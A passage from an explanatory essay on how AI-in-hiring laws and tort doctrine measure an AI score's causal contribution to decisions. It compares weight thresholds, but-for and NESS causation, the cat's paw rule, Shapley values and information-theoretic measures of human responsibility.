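| AI 40, interviewer 35, reference check 25 | Met | Not met |
| AI 40, interviewer 40, reference check 20 | Not met | Not met |
| AI 20, eight other factors at 10 each | Met | Not met |
| AI 15, seventeen other factors at 5 each | Met | Not met |
| AI 49, interviewer 51 | Not met | Not met |
| AI 60, interviewer 25, reference check 15 | Met | Met |

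The tests always agree when there are only two factors, but when there are more, a plurality test can cover factors with fairly little weight, as the fourth row shows. It therefore doesn't reliably exclude minor inputs, which was one of the main reasons for ranking factors.

A plurality test also depends on how the employer counts its factors. The employer in the hiring example could describe the interview and the reference check as one "human assessment" worth 60 points. The AI score would then be the second-heaviest factor, and New York's second case would not apply, even though candidates were assessed the same way as before. A majority test avoids this problem because regrouping the human inputs doesn't change their total.

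However, a majority test might cover very little. In the hiring example, an AI score worth more than half of the points would be worth at least 51. A candidate with a favourable score would advance, and a candidate without one could get no more than 49. The AI score would so meet the majority test only if the interviewer and the reference check no longer mattered, in which case the AI would in effect have replaced human judgement.

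Supporters of New York's rule can't rely much on the workers' compensation precedent, because it supports ranking causes in general but not New York's way of ranking them. Under Florida's standard, a factor with 40% of the responsibility doesn't qualify, so the 40-point AI score would fall outside the law.

It is also doubtful that the heaviest factor "really decides". Any two favourable inputs are enough to advance a candidate, so the employer could change the points to 35 for the AI, 35 for the interviewer and 30 for the reference check without changing any candidate's result. But the AI would then tie with the interviewer, and the employer would no longer need an audit under the second case.

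### "Principal basis" bills

Some state legislators have used the phrase "principal basis" instead of comparing weights. In 2025, Virginia's legislature passed House Bill 2094, on high-risk AI systems, which defined a "substantial factor" partly by whether the AI output was the principal basis for a decision. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill that March.

In ordinary English, the principal basis for a decision is the main reason for it. This sounds like a plurality test, which the 40-point AI score would probably meet. But a court might think a score can't be the principal basis when 60 of the 100 points come from elsewhere. A legislature could also define the phrase to mean that no person gave the matter meaningful consideration, which would make it a replacement test again. The phrase doesn't imply that every employer has a table of weights, but a court would still have to work out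 what to compare.

### Weight when nobody has written down a formula

Many employers have no points system. A manager reads the AI score, the interview notes and the reference, then decides. The Retail Council of New York State, which represents 5,000 stores, asked the department whether "weighted" meant a mathematical calculation or an objective set of criteria for reviewing candidates. The final rule does not define the word.

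"Weight" could mean the importance that the employer instructs managers to give each input, for example in a handbook that ranks the AI score as the most important evidence. It could also mean the importance that a manager consciously gives each input, or how closely past decisions followed the AI score compared with the interview and the reference.

A manager's account of which factor matters most can easily conflict with the record of decisions. Suppose a manager sincerely believes that the interview matters most, but nearly every candidate interviews well. The interview then does little to separate the candidates, and most of those who advance may be the ones with high AI scores, which would suggest that the score has the most weight. The manager could still be right that a terrible interview would rule anyone out, even if the AI score usually makes the difference.

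Credo AI told the department that "very few organizations" measure how much a tool's output contributes to a human decision compared with other factors. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the algorithm auditing company ORCAA, said that managers often consider all the factors at once, sometimes without explicit weights. An employer could then argue that its tool was outside all three cases, although "a thumb on the scale could still make things really unfair". O'Neil asked for a list of specific uses that the law did or didn't cover. The department's slides later gave its three examples, but the one about weight doesn't help a manager who never assigned weights, because the employer in it has already given the software more weight than the human scores.

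In the City of New York slides, the department advised employers to keep records of the electronic tools they use in hiring, how they use them and what other methods they use to evaluate candidates. This was a compliance tip, and the rule doesn't require it. BSA, a trade association for software companies, had asked whether a company must produce evidence that its tool is out of scope when users can disregard the score. The draft didn't address this, which BSA took to mean no. If that is correct, an employer can decide for itself that the AI score isn't the heaviest factor and keep no record that would let anyone check.

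## The case for covering any AI input that made a real contribution

A law does not need to rank factors if it covers every AI output that made a real contribution to a decision, even when other inputs contributed more. In the hiring example, the employer could not then escape its duties by giving the interview as many points as the AI score or by counting the human inputs as a single factor.

Supporters rely on an old idea in tort law, the law of civil wrongs for which courts award compensation. A harm can have several causes, and each can be a full cause. For the candidate with a good interview but an unfavourable AI score and a bad reference, reversing either bad input would have changed the result. The employer can't excuse a faulty AI score by pointing to the bad reference, since the reference alone would not have stopped this candidate.

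The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of US case law called "Restatements", which courts often follow but don't have to. Under a draft of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, wrongful conduct need only be one of the causes of a harm, and the others may be "innocent or tortious, known or unknown".

The Restatement's rules were written for physical injuries, and courts apply them after somebody has been hurt. Deciding which AI tools a statute should cover is a different task, and the rules don't always suit it.

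### But-for causation

Robertson (2009), in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts*, breaks the but-for test into steps. A court identifies the injury and the defendant's negligent conduct, then imagines that conduct corrected just enough to be non-negligent, with everything else unchanged. It asks whether the claimant would probably have escaped the injury. If a speeding driver could not have stopped in time even at a safe speed, the speeding did not cause the collision.

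This helps decide what to imagine in place of the AI score. Suppose a tool wrongly treats a year of parental leave as a sign of unreliability. The court would imagine the employer using a tool without that flaw, rather than no tool at all. If the corrected score would still have been unfavourable, the flaw made no difference to the candidate, even if the score did. But a statute's notice duties usually apply before anyone has found a flaw, so it remains unclear what to imagine when deciding whether the statute covers a decision.

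The but-for test works when there are several causes. In *Doull v. Foster* (2021), reproduced on FindLaw, the highest court in Massachusetts considered a claim against a nurse practitioner who had negligently failed to diagnose a patient's blood clots. A defence expert testified that the clots had been there so long that an earlier diagnosis would not have changed the outcome, and the jury found that the negligence had not caused the patient's death. Her family argued that the jury should have used a looser test because there were several possible causes. The court disagreed, saying that the but-for test is most useful in such cases because it separates actual causes from carelessness that made no difference to the outcome.

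The but-for test fails when an outcome is overdetermined. Suppose a candidate gets an unfavourable AI score, a bad interview and a bad reference, for a total of 0 points. Reversing any one would bring the total to 40 at most, and the employer would still reject the candidate. None of the three is therefore a but-for cause. Under this test, an employer with a discriminatory AI tool would be safest when everything else also went against the candidate.

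Robertson discusses an Alabama case with a similar problem, *Saunders System v. Adams* (1928). A company rented out a car with no brakes, and the driver ran into someone without ever pressing the brake pedal. Correcting either failure alone would not have prevented the accident, so the court's reasoning would have cleared both the company and the driver. The torts scholar William Prosser thought this badly wrong. The same problem could arise with an AI tool if its override function is broken and the reviewer never tries to use it.

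### The "substantial factor" test

Courts needed another rule for cases like the two fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the railway negligently started a fire that merged with another fire and destroyed the claimant's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held the railway liable because its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage.

The Restatement (Second) of Torts turned this into a rule. If two forces are at work, one because of the defendant's negligence, and each "of itself is sufficient to bring about harm", a jury may find that the negligence was a substantial factor. Robertson gives the example of a police officer who died from two bullet wounds a split second apart, each fatal. His protective vest should have stopped one of the bullets. An appeals court held that the vest's manufacturer could not escape liability simply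 because the other bullet would have killed him anyway, although the manufacturer won on a different ground.

The original rule is narrower than its name suggests. The AI score is worth 40 points, but an unfavourable score is not sufficient for rejection, because a candidate with a good interview and a good reference still gets 60 points. A bad interview or a bad reference is not sufficient either. The case of the candidate with 0 points would therefore fail this test as well as the but-for test.

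Many courts used the phrase much more loosely, which is largely why the ALI dropped it. The Massachusetts court, which followed the ALI, explained that the test can be both too strict and too lenient. A jury might excuse someone whose conduct was necessary for the harm because it didn't consider the contribution "substantial". It might also call serious negligence substantial without asking whether the negligence made any difference. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, make the more basic complaint that phrases like this are "merely labels applied to an unexplained conclusion".

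One of the Massachusetts judges defended the old test, arguing that asking jurors what would have happened otherwise invites speculation, especially when defendants blame somebody who isn't on trial. An employer in an AI case could do this by blaming a developer that the candidate hadn't sued. The majority doubted that the old test had worked as well as the judge believed, but kept it for now in cases about asbestos and other toxic substances, where it may be impossible to tell which exposures were necessary for the disease.

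Often nobody knows how much a manager relied on an AI system's score. An employer could have reduced that uncertainty by keeping better records, whereas the uncertainty about asbestos comes from the limits of medical science.

The phrase "substantial factor" is still in use. In Colorado Lawyer, Wagner cites the Restatement (Second) to argue that causation in AI cases depends on whether reliance on the tool was a substantial factor in the harm. One of Colorado's two draft standards for its AI act also uses the phrase, but to determine coverage, not tort liability.

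### Sections 26 and 27 of the Restatement (Third)

Section 26 of the Restatement (Third) adopts the but-for test for ordinary cases, and Section 27 adds a rule for overdetermined ones. Under Section 27, each of several acts counts as a factual cause if it would have caused the harm by itself at that moment, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022). This rule covers the two fires, but read literally it doesn't cover the candidate with 0 points, because no single unfavourable input could have caused the rejection alone.

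The ALI's official comments go further. Under comment f, an act that needed help from other acts can still be a factual cause if it was necessary to at least one "causal set" that was sufficient for the harm. In one illustration, three people independently lean on a car at the edge of a cliff, each with half the force needed to push it over. Any two would have been enough, so all three are causes, and the hiring example has the same structure.

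Robertson applies the comment to *Warren v. Parkhurst* (1904), in which 26 mill owners each discharged a trivial amount of pollution into a creek and together ruined it. If it took 20 mills to ruin the creek, each of the 26 would be a cause, because it could complete a set of 20 with any 19 of the others. The court reasoned differently, holding the mill owners liable as if they had acted together because each knew what the others were doing.

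Not everyone accepts causal sets. Robertson found no court decision that used them, and the lawyer Tory Weigand objected in 2019 that they allow a finding of causation where the conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. The Massachusetts court called them an optional aid that leaves the legal standard unchanged. Its new jury instruction for overdetermined cases requires each cause to be "sufficient without the other", and the inputs in the hiring example do not meet that test. So a candidate with three unfavourable inputs might get different answers about causation in different states, or under different parts of the same Restatement.

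### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The theory behind comment f is older than the Restatement. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré pointed out that a condition can be necessary in the weak sense that a set of conditions jointly sufficient for the outcome would not be sufficient without it. Wright revived and extended this idea in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) and called such a condition a NESS cause, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Ingeborg Puppe had begun to develop a similar account in German in 1980, but she and Wright did not learn of each other's work until much later.

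To apply the test, one looks for a set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the outcome, then removes any the set doesn't need to remain sufficient. Each remaining condition is a cause. Without the removal step, one could add the colour of the interviewer's shirt to an already sufficient set and call it a cause of the rejection.

The next table shows what happens in the hiring example when only the listed inputs are unfavourable.

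| Unfavourable inputs | Points if everything else is favourable | Enough for rejection? |
|---|---|---|
| AI score | 60 | No |
| Interviewer | 65 | No |
| Reference check | 75 | No |
| AI score and interviewer | 25 | Yes |
| AI score and reference check | 35 | Yes |
| Interviewer and reference check | 40 | Yes |

Any two unfavourable inputs are sufficient for rejection, but one alone is not. If all three inputs are unfavourable, each is a necessary member of two sufficient pairs, so each is a NESS cause. Wright and Puppe give the same analysis of three people who vote for a proposal that needs only two votes. Someone harmed by the proposal could hold each voter responsible, and no voter could avoid responsibility by arguing that the other two votes were enough.

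The test gives the same answer if the employer changes the points to 34, 33 and 33, which is what supporters of a contribution standard want. But it doesn't help decide which cause mattered most.

It also handles cases in which one cause takes effect before another can. Wright and Puppe imagine someone who drinks a lethal dose of poison and is then beheaded before it takes effect. The poison would have been enough to kill, but it didn't have time to, so only the beheading is a cause of the death. Similarly, if an AI tool filters out an applicant before the interview, the interview can't be a cause of the rejection because it never took place. The employer may be right that the interviewer would have rejected the applicant anyway, but that bears on how much harm the tool did, not on what caused the rejection.

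Wright and Puppe disagree about one kind of case that could easily arise with AI. Suppose the employer makes the interview worth 50 points, the AI score 30 and the reference 20. A candidate has a good reference but an unfavourable interview and AI score. The bad interview is enough for rejection, because it leaves at most 50 points. The AI score is neither necessary nor sufficient for rejection, and no trimmed set seems to need it.

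Wright would still count the AI score as a cause. The candidate lost 50 points in the interview, so they lost *at least* 20 there, and losing at least 20 in the interview plus 30 from the AI score is enough for rejection. Puppe refuses to redescribe an actual condition in this way when it was sufficient by itself. Only Wright's version therefore treats an AI score that merely agrees with a decisive interviewer as a cause. The US Chamber of Commerce's complaint about covering AI outputs that people happen to agree with is stronger against that version.

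The test is also difficult to apply because it needs a rule for which combinations are sufficient. The hiring example has such a rule, but a manager who considers everything together may not. Wright and Puppe admit it will often be hard to prove that one reason among many was a cause of a decision.

### Causes that made no difference

Even if the AI score was a NESS cause of the rejection, it may seem odd to compensate a candidate who would have been rejected anyway. Suppose the candidate with 0 points received a discriminatory AI score but a fair interview and a fair reference. The interview and reference alone were enough for rejection.

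*Anderson* supports covering any AI input that made a real contribution. Sebok (2024) explains that section 27 firmly follows *Anderson*, so a wrongful cause still counts when an innocent one would have done the same damage at the same time. For the wrongdoer, it is just luck that another sufficient cause was present.

Michael Green, one of the two scholars who drafted the Restatement (Third), thought this hard to reconcile with the way courts calculate damages. Robertson illustrates the problem with a parachutist whose parachutes have all failed. Someone who shoots the parachutist a few seconds before impact might owe nothing, because the parachutist had almost no life left to lose. If the bullet strikes at the same instant the parachutist hits the ground, *Anderson* seems to require full damages. Robertson would accept this tension rather than overturn a long line of cases.

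Wright and Puppe treat the fact that the claimant is no worse off as a limit on responsibility, separate from causation. This seems the better approach for AI decisions. The candidate can have a right to know that a discriminatory score contributed to the rejection, and the employer a duty to fix it, without the candidate having a claim to the lost salary.

### Biased advice and the "cat's paw"

In employment law, the closest existing rule to one about AI advice concerns biased human advisers. In a "cat's paw" case, a biased supervisor gets an unbiased manager to dismiss someone. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey that wants chestnuts from a fire persuades a cat to pull them out, and the cat burns its paw.

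Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and army reservist. He said that two supervisors who disliked his military service had invented work rules just for him and then reported him for breaking them. Linda Buck, the hospital's vice president of human resources, dismissed him after considering the report and other information. Staub sued under USERRA, a federal law that protects members of the armed services. A jury awarded him $57,640, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had relied on more than the supervisors' advice, according to Employer Law Report's *Supreme Court Upholds Cat's Paw Liability* (2011).

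The US Supreme Court sided with Staub by eight votes to none. According to SCOTUSblog's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, an employer can be liable if a supervisor does something out of anti-military bias and intends it to lead to a dismissal or similar action, and if the act is a "proximate cause" of that result. A proximate cause is closely enough connected to the harm for the law to attach responsibility to it.

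The hospital argued that Buck's own investigation should have cleared it. The Court refused to make an investigation an automatic defence (SCOTUSblog's *Opinion recap*). Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed with the result, would have made it one if the investigation was independent (Troutman's *After "Cat's Paw" Case, Employers May Still Land On Their Feet*). Under the majority's approach, the biased report may remain a cause if the investigator takes it into account without finding that the dismissal was "entirely justified" apart from it (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *The Supreme Court Adopts a Proximate Cause Test for Cat's Paw Discrimination Claim*).

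*Staub*'s reasoning requires a more demanding review than the replacement view does. Under California's regulations, a manager provides human involvement if they study the AI score and everything else and have authority to change the result. Under *Staub*'s reasoning, the manager would also have to decide whether the rejection was justified without the AI score.

The candidate with a good interview, a bad reference and an unfavourable AI score would have 35 of the remaining 60 points without the score, or about 58%. That would be enough if the employer kept the same 51% standard. A manager who confirms this rejection hasn't removed the AI score's influence. For the candidate with 0 points, the manager could find ample reason for rejection in the interview and the reference.

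The comparison with AI is limited because an AI tool doesn't dislike reservists or intend anyone's dismissal. If a recruiter deliberately set the tool to mark down reservists, the recruiter would be the biased adviser and the tool only a means. If the tool had learned to do this from old hiring data without anyone intending it, *Staub*'s rule wouldn't fit, and the candidate would need a different legal theory, such as the US rules on practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage. *Staub*'s account of when a later decision-maker leaves an earlier influence in place does carry over to AI.

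### "Motivating factor" and but-for causation in discrimination law

US discrimination statutes don't all use the same causal test. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, prohibits an employment practice if one of these was "a motivating factor", even if other factors played a part. USERRA has similar wording, as the Supreme Court noted in *Staub* (JURIST, *Supreme Court finds employer liable in discrimination suit*, 2011). But the Court required but-for causation for age discrimination in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) and for claims that an employer retaliated against someone for complaining in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013).

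The difference matters most when more than one factor would have been enough to produce the decision. Suppose a recruiter rigs the AI tool against a protected group, and an applicant from that group also has a bad interview and a bad reference, both fair. If the group is older applicants, the claim would probably fail, since the employer would have rejected this applicant anyway.

If the tool was rigged against reservists, the candidate could show that military service was a motivating factor. Under the text of USERRA quoted in Faegre Drinker (2011), the employer would then escape liability if it proved it would have taken the same action anyway. If the tool was rigged against a religious group, the same proof would only limit what the candidate could recover under Title VII, and the employer would still have broken the law.

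Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in a 1989 dissent that any standard weaker than but-for causation imposes "liability without causation". Supporters of NESS would reply that a factor can be a cause without being a but-for cause. The rigged score helped to complete two of the three sets of conditions that were sufficient for rejection, so it had a real connection to the result even though removing it would not have changed that result.

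The but-for test is also broad. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court called it "sweeping" because events often have many but-for causes. A rejected candidate doesn't have to show that discrimination was the only or main reason. An AI score can be a but-for cause of a rejection and still carry less weight than the interview, which weakens the case for a predominance threshold.

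### When a person makes the final choice

A developer might accept that its AI score influenced a hiring decision and still argue that a person's choice broke the chain of causation. Hart and Honoré gave this argument some support, because they thought that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally stops us from tracing the result back to the first. Wright and Puppe accept Hart and Honoré's weak sense of necessity but reject their attempt to single out some causes as the "real" ones. Wright and Puppe regard that selection as a judgement about responsibility.

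Even on Hart and Honoré's view, a manager who relies on a misleading score isn't acting on full information. Negligence law also often holds people responsible for what others foreseeably do. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) discuss the Restatement's rule that conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with or permits another person's misconduct. Their example is a man who hands his car keys to a friend he knows is very drunk.

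In Colorado Lawyer, Wagner applies similar reasoning to AI. In Colorado, a later act generally removes responsibility for an earlier one only if the later act was both unforeseeable and fully independent. A manager who follows an AI score is using the tool as designed, so this will seldom count as unforeseeable. A developer would have a better argument if an employer ranked candidates using the output of a tool built to schedule interviews.

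Wagner finds a precedent in Colossus, a program that many insurers used from the late 1990s to value injury claims. Colossus applied fixed rules and did not learn from data. Insurers called it advisory and said their adjusters could depart from its figures, but litigation and regulators' investigations suggested that it often put strong pressure on settlements. According to Wagner, courts treated the program as part of the insurer's own conduct. The article supports this with only two court cases and a settlement between the insurer Allstate and state regulators, which suggests how courts may approach AI advice but does not show an established rule.

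### The objection that almost everything contributes

Critics usually complain that a contribution standard has no natural stopping point. If an AI scheduling tool assigns a candidate to the strictest interviewer, and a more lenient one would have passed the candidate, the tool is a but-for cause of the rejection. Robertson calls the causal-set approach "potentially nearly boundless" because it puts so few limits on which sets one can construct.

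The ALI considered a version of this problem in which eight people push a parked car over a cliff. Seven of them each supply 33% of the force needed, and the eighth, Harriet, supplies 1%. Harriet and any three of the others together supply exactly 100%, so she is a factual cause under section 27. But she is not liable for the harm under section 36, which exempts anyone who makes "only a trivial contribution" to a causal set.

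The ALI justifies section 36 on grounds of fairness and administrative cost. Robertson thinks this is the wrong reason, because no ordinary person would say that Harriet did any harm. The reason matters less to a legislature than the result, which is that a contribution standard can set a minimum. Colorado, for example, excludes de minimis factors.

But a floor based on weight would work badly. Suppose the interview is worth 50 points, the reference 49 and an AI score 1. A candidate with a good interview and a bad reference has 50 points and needs 51, so the AI score decides the result. This happens in two of the eight possible combinations of inputs, so if all eight were equally common, a tool with 1% of the points would decide a quarter of the applications. Section 36 wouldn't excuse the tool in those cases, because it applies only to causal sets under section 27, and the AI score is an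 ordinary but-for cause. A sensible floor would therefore depend on how often the AI output changes results.

Tort law also limits the *scope* of liability. Under section 29, people are generally responsible only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. If the developer of the scheduling tool had carelessly left it open to hackers, the developer would be responsible for stolen data but not for the candidate's rejection by a strict interviewer, even though the tool helped cause that rejection.

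Scope of liability can't narrow a statute that imposes duties before anything has gone wrong, since there is no careless act to compare with the harm. The legislature has to exclude harmless uses in advance, for example by listing the tasks it wants to cover, as the EU's AI Act does. It can also set different thresholds for different duties. Telling candidates that an AI score will be one of several inputs costs much less than an independent audit, so a low threshold is easier to defend for notice than for every duty.

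## The case for dividing responsibility into shares

A contribution standard treats an AI score as a cause whether it mattered a great deal or only just enough to count. Supporters of a fourth position would instead give each input, and the people behind it, a numerical share of responsibility for the outcome. A larger share would bring heavier duties or require them to pay more.

Supporters of dividing responsibility into shares argue mainly that influence comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no test loses information. *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, gives the example of an election. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, each of the 11 voters is a cause of the victory. But each seems less responsible than if the vote had been 6–5, when any one of the winner's supporters could have changed the result.

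Dividing responsibility into shares might also remove some arbitrary cut-offs. Under one such cut-off, a New York employer can avoid an audit by moving five points from the AI score to the reference check. A share based on results would stay the same after that change.

Juries in negligence cases often divide fault into percentages, and Colorado's AI act makes developers and deployers answer for discrimination according to their relative fault. Ordinary people also seem to think of responsibility as a matter of degree. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado, who had groups play a triangle-counting game and asked how responsible each player was for the result. Chockler and Halpern's graded measure of responsibility predicted the answers better than a simple counterfactual test did. The experiments are evidence of how people assign responsibility,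 but people could be wrong to assign it that way.

### Counting the changes needed to make a factor decisive

Chockler and Halpern define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. If the outcome already depends on it, k is 0 and the degree is 1. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

In the 11–0 election, five voters would have to switch sides before another voter's switch could change the result. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6. In a 1001–0 election it would be 1/501, and in a 6–5 election it would be 1 for each of the winner's supporters.

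In the hiring example, the candidate whose three inputs are all unfavourable would still fall short if only the AI score were reversed, because the total would be 40. If the interview had also been favourable, the candidate would have had 35 points from it, and a good AI score would have raised the total to 75. One other change makes the AI score decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. The interview and the reference check each have the same degree of responsibility.

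For a candidate with a good reference and nothing else, the AI score and the interview each have a degree of 1, because reversing either would change the result. The reference has a degree of 0.

These numbers don't add up to one, because a degree of responsibility measures how close a factor came to being decisive, and several factors can be decisive at once. The degrees total 1.5 for the candidate with no favourable inputs and 2 for the candidate with a good reference. If a court used them to divide a $90,000 loss in the first case, it would order three payments of $45,000. It could rescale them so that each party paid a third, but the definition doesn't require this.

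The degree of responsibility can also depend on how someone models the events. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. In a simple model, the bottle breaks if either of them throws. Suzy's degree of responsibility is then 1/2, because her throw is decisive only if Billy doesn't throw. A more detailed model records whose rock hit the bottle. If one holds fixed that Billy's rock never hit it, Suzy's throw is decisive without any other change, and her degree is 1. Some people may object that Billy never misses, so it makes no sense to imagine him throwing and not hitting the bottle. If the model excludes that possibility, Suzy's degree goes back to 1/2.

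If an AI tool filters out an applicant whom the interviewer would have rejected anyway, the tool is in Suzy's position. An expert witness for the developer would have a reason to prefer the causal model that halves the tool's degree of responsibility.

### The Shapley value and voting power

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a fair way to divide what a group achieves together. In *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) say it is appealing because it is the only measure that satisfies a fairly simple set of conditions and because people can apply it to almost anything.

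Suppose there are n factors, and v(S) is the value that a group of factors S achieves without the rest. The share of factor i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S that doesn't include i. The first bracket is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, and the second is the difference i makes when it joins S. So φᵢ is the average difference i makes when the factors arrive in a random order.

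The shares meet four conditions. They always add up to the total. Factors that make the same difference to every group get equal shares, and a factor that never makes a difference gets nothing. If two games are added together, each factor's share in the combined game is the sum of its shares in the two games.

In 1954, Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik applied this to voting. They gave a group the value 1 if it could pass a proposal and 0 if it couldn't. A voter's share, called the Shapley-Shubik index, is the proportion of orders in which that voter's arrival turns a group that can't pass the proposal into one that can.

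The three inputs in the hiring example can arrive in six orders. No single favourable input reaches 51 points, but any two together do, so the second to arrive always brings the total to at least 51. Each input comes second in two of the six orders, so the AI score, the interview and the reference check each have an index of 1/3, although they carry 40, 35 and 25 points.

So an employer's published weights can be a poor guide to influence. In the next table, the points stay the same and only the total a candidate needs to advance changes.

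| Points needed | AI score (40) | Interviewer (35) | Reference check (25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 51 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 61 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 66 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 76 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Raising the pass mark from 51 to 61 doubles the AI score's index, because the interviewer and the reference check can no longer advance a candidate without the AI score. With a pass mark of 66, the reference check still carries a quarter of the points but can't change anyone's result. A law based only on weights would treat all five rows alike.

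Very small weights can also be misleading. In the earlier case of a 50-point interview, a 49-point reference and a 1-point AI score, the interview has an index of 2/3 and the other two have 1/6 each. The AI score has as much power as the reference because a candidate needs a good interview and at least one of the other two to pass.

The index describes a decision rule, not what happened to a particular candidate. Baier and colleagues distinguish "forward" measures, which describe how much power each factor has over possible outcomes, from "backward" measures, which explain an outcome that has already occurred. For example, a candidate with a good interview and a good reference advances with 60 points despite a bad AI score. The AI score's index is still 1/3, even though the score counted against the candidate.

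One can adapt the Shapley value to a past decision. For a rejection, one could start with three favourable inputs, replace them with the candidate's actual inputs one at a time, and give credit to whichever replacement causes the rejection. Averaging each input's credit over the six possible orders of replacement gives the results below.

| Rejected candidate | Measure | AI score | Interviewer | Reference check |
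|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs unfavourable | Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All inputs unfavourable | Shapley share | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Only the reference favourable | Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the reference favourable | Shapley share | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The Shapley shares add up to one, so a court could use them to divide damages. But they depend on starting from three favourable inputs, and a less favourable starting point might be reasonable for a candidate with an average interview. The but-for test also requires a choice about what to imagine in a factor's place. The shares depend on what counts as one factor too, and can change if the employer divides its AI tool in two. Related methods for explaining an AI model's output have further measurement problems.

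Qi and colleagues object that the Shapley value can give more blame to whoever contributes more to a shared task. An interviewer who does most of the work, and does it well, may get the largest share of the blame when something goes wrong. This objection is strongest if people treat a share of influence as a share of blame. It should matter less to an employer trying to find out which input to test first.

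### Measuring the human share with information theory

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, approach the problem from the human side. Their main example is an autonomous weapon that detects targets and needs a person's approval before it fires. They ask how uncertain the outcome remains once one knows everything the automated system observed, inferred and recommended. They attribute the remaining uncertainty to the human. The formula is:

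Human share = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome and Y is the system's information. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty calculated as −Σ p log₂ p over the possible results, where p is the probability of each. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain result has 0. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once Y is known. The human share is 0 if the system's information removes all uncertainty about the outcome, and 1 if it removes none.

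Suppose all eight combinations in the hiring example are equally common. Half the candidates advance, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Candidates with a good AI score advance 75% of the time, and those with a bad one advance 25% of the time. Knowing the AI score still leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, so the human share is 81% if we count the interview and the reference check as human. If the interviewer always copies the AI score, the human share falls to zero, even though the human inputs still account for 60 of the 100 points.

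If we reverse the roles, the same formula gives the AI a share of 50%, not the remaining 19%. The AI score decides the result when the two human inputs disagree, which happens half the time, and makes no difference otherwise. Knowing both human inputs therefore leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the result, which gives the AI its 50% share. The two shares total 131% because each includes the cases in which the result depends on a combination of human and AI inputs. ResQu is more useful for measuring how much a person adds to an automated system than for dividing responsibility between them.

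The formula also doesn't distinguish agreement from deference. The interviewer might never see the AI score but still reach the same verdict 90% of the time, because the interviewer and the AI respond to the same strengths. If the reference check remains independent, the human share then drops from 81% to about 29%, even though nobody has deferred to the AI. Douer and Meyer describe their measure as the human's *unique* contribution, so this isn't a mathematical error. But Crenshaw's objection that people may agree with an AI output for their own reasons would still apply to a low score.

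Calculating the share requires either a large record of past decisions or a good model of how the person and the system behave. That behaviour must also be stable, which is doubtful if interviewers are still learning how far to trust a new tool. Douer and Meyer went on to test their model in laboratory experiments and in a workplace.

### Obeying a false alarm at a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a container is empty, a sensor alerts the control room, and an operator presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor wrongly signals that a full container is empty. If the operator then flushes it, the detergent ruins the milk.

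The operators estimated that, without the alert, they could correctly judge 90% of the time whether a container was empty. But 99.975% of alerts were true. Even when an operator suspected a false alert, there was about a 99.8% chance that the container was empty. Going to check an empty container cost an average of 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a full one cost 5,040. On these figures, the expected cost of checking was about 748 shekels, compared with 11 for obeying the alert. A rational operator would always obey, so the operator's share of responsibility was zero.

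The researchers then described an operator who had obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. They asked five people at the factory, each in a different job, how responsible this operator was. The control-room operator thought the person bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the person fully responsible, and the finance chief and the quality manager gave similar scores. Five people at one factory are too few to show a general pattern, but managers who gave these answers could easily punish someone for following a sensible policy.

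The managers had a point about causation, however. The milk would have survived if the operator had checked that container, so pressing the button was a but-for cause of the loss. Its degree of responsibility is 1 under Chockler and Halpern's definition, but its ResQu share is 0. The degree of responsibility describes a particular mistake, while the ResQu share describes what the operator adds over many alerts. A court deciding who should pay for the milk and an engineer deciding whether the job needs a person have good reasons to use different measures.

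One event doesn't provide enough data to calculate entropy. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore proposed another measure for past decisions. It compares the person's final beliefs with what the system's information alone would have supported, and with what the person's own information alone would have supported. The human share is:

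D(final, system) / [D(final, system) + D(final, human)]

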